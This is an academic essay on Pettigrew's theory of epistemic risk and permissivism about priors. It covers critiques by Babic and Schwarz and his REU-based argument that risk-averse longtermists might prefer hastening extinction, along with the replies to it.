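Babic, who reviewed the book for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* in March 2025, accepts this, but finds it hard to tell an update from a restart. The evidence and the credences before and after can be exactly the same in both cases. The only difference is whether the person still treats the old credences as authoritative, and Pettigrew offers no test for that. His distinction makes sense, but it cannot rule out someone who restarts every morning.

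Schwarz targets the same weakness, asking why a person's attitudes to risk at the very start of life should govern their credences for ever. They could instead choose a new prior at each moment and update it on their total evidence. As Schwarz recognises, a risk-inclined person's credences might then fluctuate wildly. Restricting them to a single choice keeps their opinions stable, but Pettigrew weakens this restriction by allowing restarts.

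Pettigrew also questions how much weight the intuition against shuffling should carry. He thinks such intuitions amount to a hope that every body of evidence has one rational response. He compares this to David Hilbert's hope for a complete axiomatisation of mathematics, which may have been reasonable but was no argument that one existed. This reply is unfair to the critics, because one can object to shuffling without believing in a single rational response. A rule that people should keep their credences until they have a reason to change them would forbid shuffling but still let them choose among several priors at the start. Pettigrew could accept such a rule and remain a permissivist, but he would have to give up the claim that restarting is never irrational.

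### Whether the weights measure an attitude to risk

Schwarz doubts that Hurwicz weights represent an attitude to risk. A person might enjoy taking risks but believe they are unlucky, and so expect the worst whenever they gamble. Schwarz would instead represent aversion to risk in the utilities, by giving a lower utility to outcomes that a person reaches through a risky choice. Pettigrew cannot do this, because he holds that the only thing that matters about a credence is its accuracy.

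Hurwicz weights also stay the same however bad the worst case is. Suppose utility is proportional to money and there are two worlds. You might prefer a gamble that pays $10,000 or $900,000 to one that pays $1 million or loses $10,000, because you don't want to lose money. You might also prefer a gamble that pays $8,000 or $20,000 to one that pays $10,000 or $12,000, because you can't lose money on either. The first preference requires a weight below 1/6 on the best case, and the second requires a weight above 1/5. As Schwarz points out, no weights fit both preferences, although together they seem reasonable. The example is less troubling for credences, because no particular level of accuracy separates gains from losses.

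Babic worries instead that Pettigrew, by using risk to guide action in a recipe for selecting credences, seems to assume that people can choose what to believe. If they can't, there is no action to guide. Pettigrew partly anticipates this in a footnote, where he explains that he does not mean the procedure of picking weights and then a prior literally. GHC requires only that a person's preferences among possible credences fit some set of weights.

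The footnote rules out the idea that infants deliberate about their priors, but it doesn't explain the preferences themselves. Every prior that gives some credence to each world fits some set of weights, so we cannot tell from a person's credences whether they reflect an attitude to risk. We also cannot tell from practical decisions made without probabilities, because on Pettigrew's account nobody who already has a prior makes such decisions.

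Babic's own theory avoids the problem by using epistemic risk to assess credences rather than to choose them. In this theory, a credence's risk depends on how far apart its best and worst scores are under the scoring rule. Suppose your credence that a coin of unknown bias will land heads is 0.9. Under the Brier score, which measures inaccuracy by squared error, you score (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 if it lands heads and (0 − 0.9)² = 0.81 if it lands tails. With a credence of 0.5, you score 0.25 either way, so you take the least possible risk.

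Babic's measure of risk is also tied to entropy, which here is the inaccuracy that a credence leads you to expect of itself. For a credence p under the Brier score, this is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p),

which is 0.09 when p is 0.9 and 0.25 when p is 0.5. On Babic's account, risk and entropy always add up to the same constant. A credence of 0.9 is therefore riskier than one of 0.5 by 0.16.

Strict propriety is no obstacle to this theory, because anyone can still compare how risky the possible credences are. Babic likens this to Joyce's argument for probabilism, in which Joyce identifies a defect in incoherent credences without telling people which coherent ones to adopt. The theory does not require anyone to choose their beliefs, but it also does less than Pettigrew wants. We can use it to rank Alice's credences as riskier than Gigi's, but we would need a further principle to determine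 whether both are rational.

### Conspiracy theories and choosing for others

If bold priors can be rational, then so can some alarming beliefs. Pettigrew argues that Clifford's shipowner, who talks himself into trusting an unsafe ship, is not an example of this. If the shipowner became confident by ignoring some of his evidence, he updated incorrectly. If he deliberately changed his own opinions because confidence would be profitable, he was like someone who takes a pill to believe that the ship is safe. His mistake was to do this while he still thought, given his credences at the time, that the ship might be unsafe.

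A harder case involves a woman who starts with a high credence that Covid vaccines are part of a plot to control people. The plot theory also predicts that officials will call the vaccines safe, so their reassurances hardly affect her. If her prior is 0.9, and she thinks the reassurances have a probability of 0.9 if there is a plot and 1 if there isn't, Bayes' rule lowers her credence only to 0.81/0.91, or about 0.89. Pettigrew says that most real conspiracy theories contradict themselves or the evidence, but that someone could construct a consistent one. His account of rationality would then have to count her credence as rational.

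In his example, she destroys a vaccination centre's stock to protect people. This delays 1,000 vaccinations by a month. Fifty of the people affected catch Covid, and two of them die. Her action seems plainly immoral. Yet she acted rationally on rational credences and wanted only to help, and one might think that anyone who does this acts permissibly.

Pettigrew rejects that principle, using the example of two friends who are roped together on a Scottish mountain when the mist comes down. The leader must decide whether to go on to the summit, at the risk of serious injury, or turn back. The friends agree on how good reaching the summit would be and how bad an injury would be, but the leader is much more willing to take risks. Pettigrew thinks it would be wrong for the leader to go on, since the friend would have turned back. But if the cautious friend were leading, turning back would probably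 be permissible. Cautious people's attitudes to risk seem to count for more in such decisions, though he doubts that one very cautious person should decide for everyone else.

Pettigrew then extends this to epistemic risk. The saboteur's credence reflects an appetite for epistemic risk that few of the people she affects would share, and she should have taken their attitudes into account. She may rationally believe in the plot, but it is morally wrong for her to act on that belief at their expense. Pettigrew thinks we would be more inclined to excuse her if everyone affected had shared her view.

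The example of the hikers is a good reason to consider other people's attitudes to practical risk, but the case for extending this to epistemic risk is much weaker. People can share an attitude to epistemic risk and still disagree sharply. With two worlds and weights of 0.9 and 0.1, GHC permits a prior credence in the plot of either 0.9 or 0.1. Everyone affected might have the saboteur's appetite for epistemic risk and still be confident that the vaccines are safe. Caution doesn't necessarily favour the official account either. With only two worlds, the uniform prior gives the plot a credence of 1/2, which the same evidence lowers only to about 0.47. Her action seems to be wrong more because of which theory she favours than because of how much epistemic risk she takes.

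Some philosophers, including Rima Basu, argue that a belief can wrong people even if nobody acts on it. Antisemitic conspiracy theories are an example. Pettigrew accepts that a consistent version of such a theory could be epistemically rational, but says that believing it would still be morally repugnant and that, all things considered, nobody should. Babic finds the separation between belief and action sensible, but rightly wants more discussion of the epistemic status of conspiratorial beliefs. Most people think that the saboteur's reasoning is bad as well as her conduct, and Pettigrew can agree only if her prior is irrational. Schwarz's substantive norms might make it irrational, but Permutation Indifference rules them out.

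## Risk aversion and the long-term future: the practical argument since 2022

Longtermism is the view that the most urgent priorities are securing a long future for humanity and making the lives in it good. The usual argument for it is that the future could contain so many people that even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction does more expected good than spending the same money on people alive now. In a January 2022 draft, *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, Pettigrew argued that risk-averse people should draw something close to the opposite conclusion. He revised the paper that August and retitled it *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* The philosophy journal *The Monist* published the final version in 2024.

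Pettigrew offers the argument as a challenge to longtermism, not as advice to hasten extinction, and he admits in the August draft that he does not know what to conclude from it. He grants longtermists their theory of value and their consequentialism, roughly the view that acts are right or wrong because of how good their outcomes are. He questions their further assumption that people should maximise expected value. Consequentialism ranks outcomes, but people who are unsure what their acts will lead to also need a decision rule, and expected utility theory is only one candidate.

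### A rule for people who have probabilities

Sheila is a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species, however many she has already seen. At one reserve she is certain to see 49 new species. At another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has the higher expected utility, 50 against 49, but Pettigrew thinks it quite rational for her to choose the first.

Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility (REU) allows this. It represents a person's attitude to risk with a function r, which rises continuously from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. The value of an option is

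REU = sum over outcomes of [r(probability of doing at least this well) − r(probability of doing better)] × utility.

If r(x) = x, the expression in brackets is just the outcome's probability, and REU equals expected utility. A function that curves upwards, such as x^1.5, moves weight from the better outcomes to the worse ones. The risky reserve has an REU of 100 × r(1/2), so Sheila should choose the safe one if r(1/2) is below 0.49, as it is with an exponent as low as 1.03. With an exponent of 1.5, she would value the risky reserve at only about 35 species.

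### Four futures and two charities

In Pettigrew's model, a donor can do nothing, give to the Happy Future Fund, which tries to prevent extinction, or give to the Quiet End Foundation, which works towards a painless end to humanity. There are four possible futures. One unit of utility is a year of human life at an extremely high level of pleasure, so ten billion people living at that level for a billion years would produce 10¹⁹ units. The last column gives the REU weights for the risk function x^1.5.

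| Future | Utility | Probability if the donor does nothing | REU weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1/10⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | about 0.99 | about 0.985 |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1/10² | about 0.015 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1/10⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |

The Fund can lower the probability of extinction by 1/10⁵, and the Foundation can raise it by the same amount. The other three probabilities rise or fall in proportion. A donation to the Fund therefore makes both the long happy future and the long miserable one slightly more likely.

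Donating to the Fund is easily the best choice by expected utility. Doing nothing has an expected utility of about 9.9 × 10¹³, and donating adds about a billion. Saving a hundred young children from a fatal illness would add only about 7,000 years of life.

With x^1.5 the order reverses. In expected utility, the long happy future counts for 100 times as much as the long miserable one. REU cuts the happy future's weight by a factor of more than 300 and increases the miserable future's weight by half, so the miserable future counts for almost five times as much as the happy one. Doing nothing has an REU of about −1.1 × 10¹², and making survival more likely lowers it further. A donation to the Fund lowers REU by about 8.9 million, while one to the Foundation raises it by the same amount.

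This reversal requires an exponent above about 1.41. With an exponent of 1.5, it also requires the long miserable future to have a probability of at least about one in 24 million. Pettigrew uses one in 10 million. The Foundation still ranks higher when he tries other effect sizes and other probabilities of extinction, including the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of one in six. But he does not vary the initial odds of misery, which matter much more.

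The shape of the risk function also matters. Pettigrew describes x^1.5 as only moderately risk-averse, which is fair for gambles like Sheila's. According to Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Buchak suggests that caring five times as much about the worse half of the outcomes as about the better half is close to the limit of reasonable caution. The simplest function with this ratio rises in a straight line from 0 to 1/6 as the probability goes from 0 to 1/2, then in a steeper line to 1. Someone with this function would value Sheila's gamble at only 17 species, so they are much more cautious about even chances than someone with x^1.5. Yet a donation to the Fund raises their REU by about 320 million, because their function divides the weight of a very unlikely best case by three, while x^1.5 divides it by 300. The reversal therefore depends less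 on risk aversion in general than on how heavily a person discounts tiny chances of extremely good outcomes.

### Changing the values or the charities

Longtermists might object that the model leaves out much of what is valuable. Including animals or artificial minds would not help them, Pettigrew replies, because a long miserable future would contain more of these too. Art and science are more promising, since they could make the happy future better without making the miserable one worse. But the happy future would have to be about 2.9 times as valuable to restore the Fund's lead at an exponent of 1.5, and about nine times as valuable at 1.6. (Pettigrew's own figures are slightly lower, at 2.5 and 8.)

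One could also say that human existence is good in itself, however badly people's lives go. Pettigrew thinks we value humanity for what it can do, such as loving and creating, and in the miserable future it never does these things. Similarly, he thinks the many people who want humanity to survive want it to do so in a way that is good on balance.

The result is less robust if the charities can also improve the future. Suppose each doubles the chance of the long happy future and divides the chance of the long miserable one by n. With an exponent of 1.5, the Fund ranks higher once n exceeds about 1.01. With an exponent of 1.7, the Foundation ranks higher until n is almost 5.

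### Whose attitude to risk should count

So far the argument applies only to donors who are averse to risk. Pettigrew extends it to everyone with a larger version of his case of the roped climbers. The leader of a group of eight has no time to consult the others but knows that five of the eight would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew again thinks the leader should turn back, even though most of the group would accept the risk.

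Under Buchak's more general Risk Principle, when you choose for another person, you should use their attitude to risk if you know it, and otherwise assume they are as risk-averse as a reasonable person can be. As Pettigrew notes, Buchak argued in a 2019 lecture that preventing extinction takes priority over improving the health of people alive now, which in turn takes priority over improving the chances of a wonderful long-term future, so she did not conclude from her theory that anyone should welcome extinction.

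Pettigrew thinks Buchak's principle is too strong. If there is only a one-in-a-million chance that someone would refuse a risk, it seems acceptable to take it on their behalf. A government may build nuclear power stations even if a few reasonable citizens are too cautious to want them. You may also choose the riskier option when no outcome involves harm, as when you pick a holiday for a cautious friend. Pettigrew's amended principle covers only choices that might harm people. It requires you to combine the risk attitudes of everyone affected, giving extra weight to those who are more risk-averse. If you are unsure who will exist, you do this for each possible population and then combine the results, again giving extra weight to the more risk-averse ones. Since most people seem to be risk-averse, and future people probably will be too, he thinks even a donor who is willing to take risks may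 have to prefer the Foundation.

He leaves open how to combine the attitudes, but suggests a weighted average of people's risk functions as an illustration. With the numbers in his own model, this would undermine his conclusion. Suppose some people are risk-neutral and everyone else has the function x^1.5. If the risk-neutral people get 1% of the total weight, the average gives the long happy future enough weight to put the Fund ahead. A small minority could therefore decide the result even when most people are cautious. Another method, such as averaging the exponents, might avoid this.

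### Respect for people who may never exist

Mogensen questions whether the principle fits with the utilitarian aim of maximising total welfare. Suppose Asa and Bea are both risk-averse and face two options. The safe option gives each of them 2 units of welfare. The gamble gives 5 to one of them and nothing to the other, depending on the stock market. Both prefer the safe option, but a utilitarian will choose the gamble because it produces a total of 5 instead of 4 whatever happens. Pettigrew, who gives this example in *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), replies that any plausible rule for maximising total welfare, including the one longtermists use, can override people's unanimous preferences in this way.

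Mogensen accepts that utilitarians may have to do this. But Pettigrew wants to use other people's attitudes to risk out of respect for them, and it is hard to see how overriding what they all want for themselves could be respectful. In *Utilitarianism and risk*, Pettigrew answers that we must justify to people the attitude to risk we use, not the final choice. He compares this to his view of belief. If Asa and Bea had the same evidence but different rational priors, utilitarianism would not settle whose probabilities to use on their behalf, and we could look for ones we could justify to both.

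Mogensen is not persuaded, and it is easy to see why in the case of Asa and Bea. The gamble has the higher total whatever happens, so we would choose it with any attitude to risk. Telling Asa and Bea that we used theirs therefore does little to justify the choice to them.

Mogensen argues that properly respecting people's attitudes to risk would mean first working out how good each option is for each person, given their own attitude, and then combining the results. But this is impossible for someone who exists in only some outcomes, because they have no level of welfare in the others. We could consider only people who are certain to exist, but then the principle would have little bearing on the long-term future.

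Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, which follows Pettigrew's paper in *The Monist*, raise a related problem. If you have a child in your twenties, the child will be cautious and have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life. If you wait until your thirties, you will have a different child, who will love risk and be sure of a merely satisfactory life. Whichever child you have, that child's attitude to risk implies that you should have had the other, since the cautious child's attitude favours the sure outcome and the bold child's favours the gamble. They also doubt that the climbers example supports Pettigrew's principle, since a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent would explain it more simply. Such a duty also explains why a doctor may perform a risky operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even without knowing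 the patient's general attitude to risk.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's best objection is that even a very risk-averse donor would do better to work directly against the things that might make a long future miserable, such as permanent totalitarianism, than to give to the Foundation. In Pettigrew's model, with the risk function x^1.5, a donation to the Foundation lowers the probability of the miserable future by about 1.0 × 10⁻¹², but it also makes the good futures less likely. Moving just 0.6 × 10⁻¹² of probability from the miserable future to the mediocre one would raise REU by as much as the donation does. They add that voluntary extinction is unlikely to work, and that the more realistic routes to extinction, such as war, climate change or dangerous AI, could make a miserable future more likely. These objections make hastening extinction a poor alternative, though they don't restore the usual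 case for preventing it.

### How the two arguments are related

A short calculation shows how close REU is to the rule in Pettigrew's book. Suppose there are n worlds, each with a probability of 1/n. The probability of doing at least as well as the k-th best outcome is k/n, and the probability of doing better is (k − 1)/n. REU therefore gives that outcome a weight of

r(k/n) − r((k − 1)/n).

These weights sum to 1 and depend only on the outcome's rank, so they are Hurwicz weights. When all worlds are equally likely, maximising REU is the same as following GHC.

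With three worlds, x^1.5 gives weights of about 0.19, 0.35 and 0.46 from best to worst. Because the weights rise towards the worst case, GHC requires the uniform prior. The risk-inclined function √x gives weights of about 0.58, 0.24 and 0.18, so GHC permits a prior that assigns those credences to the three worlds in any order.

This bears on Schwarz's question of why Pettigrew preferred GHC to a risk-weighted rule. An obvious reason is that REU needs probabilities and a person choosing a prior has none, though this makes little difference in practice because GHC already treats all worlds alike. A risk function would even have an advantage, since a single function provides weights for any number of worlds.

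Even so, the practical argument differs from the book's in how much freedom it leaves people. In the book, people may have their own attitudes to epistemic risk, within limits, whereas in the practical argument morality requires even a bold donor to act on an attitude that favours the cautious. It is also hard for one person to combine the two arguments. Pettigrew grants longtermists that a long happy future is much more likely than a long miserable one, because human well-being has risen for centuries. But someone who used x^1.5 to choose a prior would start with the uniform prior, under which past trends are no guide to the future. They could accept Pettigrew's probabilities only if they were bolder about belief than about action, or used a different rule for choosing priors.

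The book and the practical argument conflict more directly over what people should do once they have probabilities. Pettigrew applies GHC only once, partly because repeated use can leave a person worse off in every world. REU has the same defect, but he applies it to choices that people make with credences throughout their lives. The book's argument that people with credences should maximise expected utility relies on the premise that equal gains and losses in equally likely worlds cancel out. That premise is not restricted to choices about belief. If it also holds for choices between charities, Sheila was wrong to choose the safe reserve, and the practical argument fails at its first step.

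### Rules that recommend against themselves

Pettigrew's later work gives longtermists another reason to reject REU. In *Choosing How to Choose* (2025), he, Catrin Campbell-Moore and Jason Konek ask whether people who use a decision theory to assess its own advice, before they know which choices they will face, will approve of that advice. With expected utility theory they always will, but with theories that allow for risk they sometimes won't.

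An example in *Lecture 4* of Pettigrew's 2025 John Locke Lectures at Oxford shows how this can happen. Verity has a credence of 1/3 that a tennis player will win, and her risk function is x². Someone will offer her a bet that pays £10 if the player wins, at a price drawn at random between £0 and £10. Once she knows the price, she should accept the bet under REU if it costs less than 10 × (1/3)², or about £1.11. But if she uses REU in advance to assess this policy, it scores about −0.07, while never betting scores 0. The policy scores worse because she is unlikely both to be offered such a low price and to win, and her risk function gives very little weight to unlikely gains.

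Pettigrew argues that a theory like this cannot be correct, because it implies that following it is irrational. He had already argued in *On choosing how to choose*, a draft from February 2023, that this counts against alternatives to expected utility theory. *The Monist* published the longtermism paper a year later, so he was developing a challenge that relies on REU and an argument against REU at the same time. The two are consistent if the longtermism paper is only a challenge, but the argument against REU gives longtermists an obvious reply.

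The book's argument is less vulnerable. According to Pettigrew, GHC sometimes approves of all the ways of choosing that it permits, and in the lectures he still defends permissivism about credences. The argument against REU also has a gap, because REU undermines itself only for some ways of being uncertain about future choices. A donor who expects to make one large gift and already knows the options might reasonably ask why it matters that REU would be a bad policy for someone facing a long series of unknown bets.
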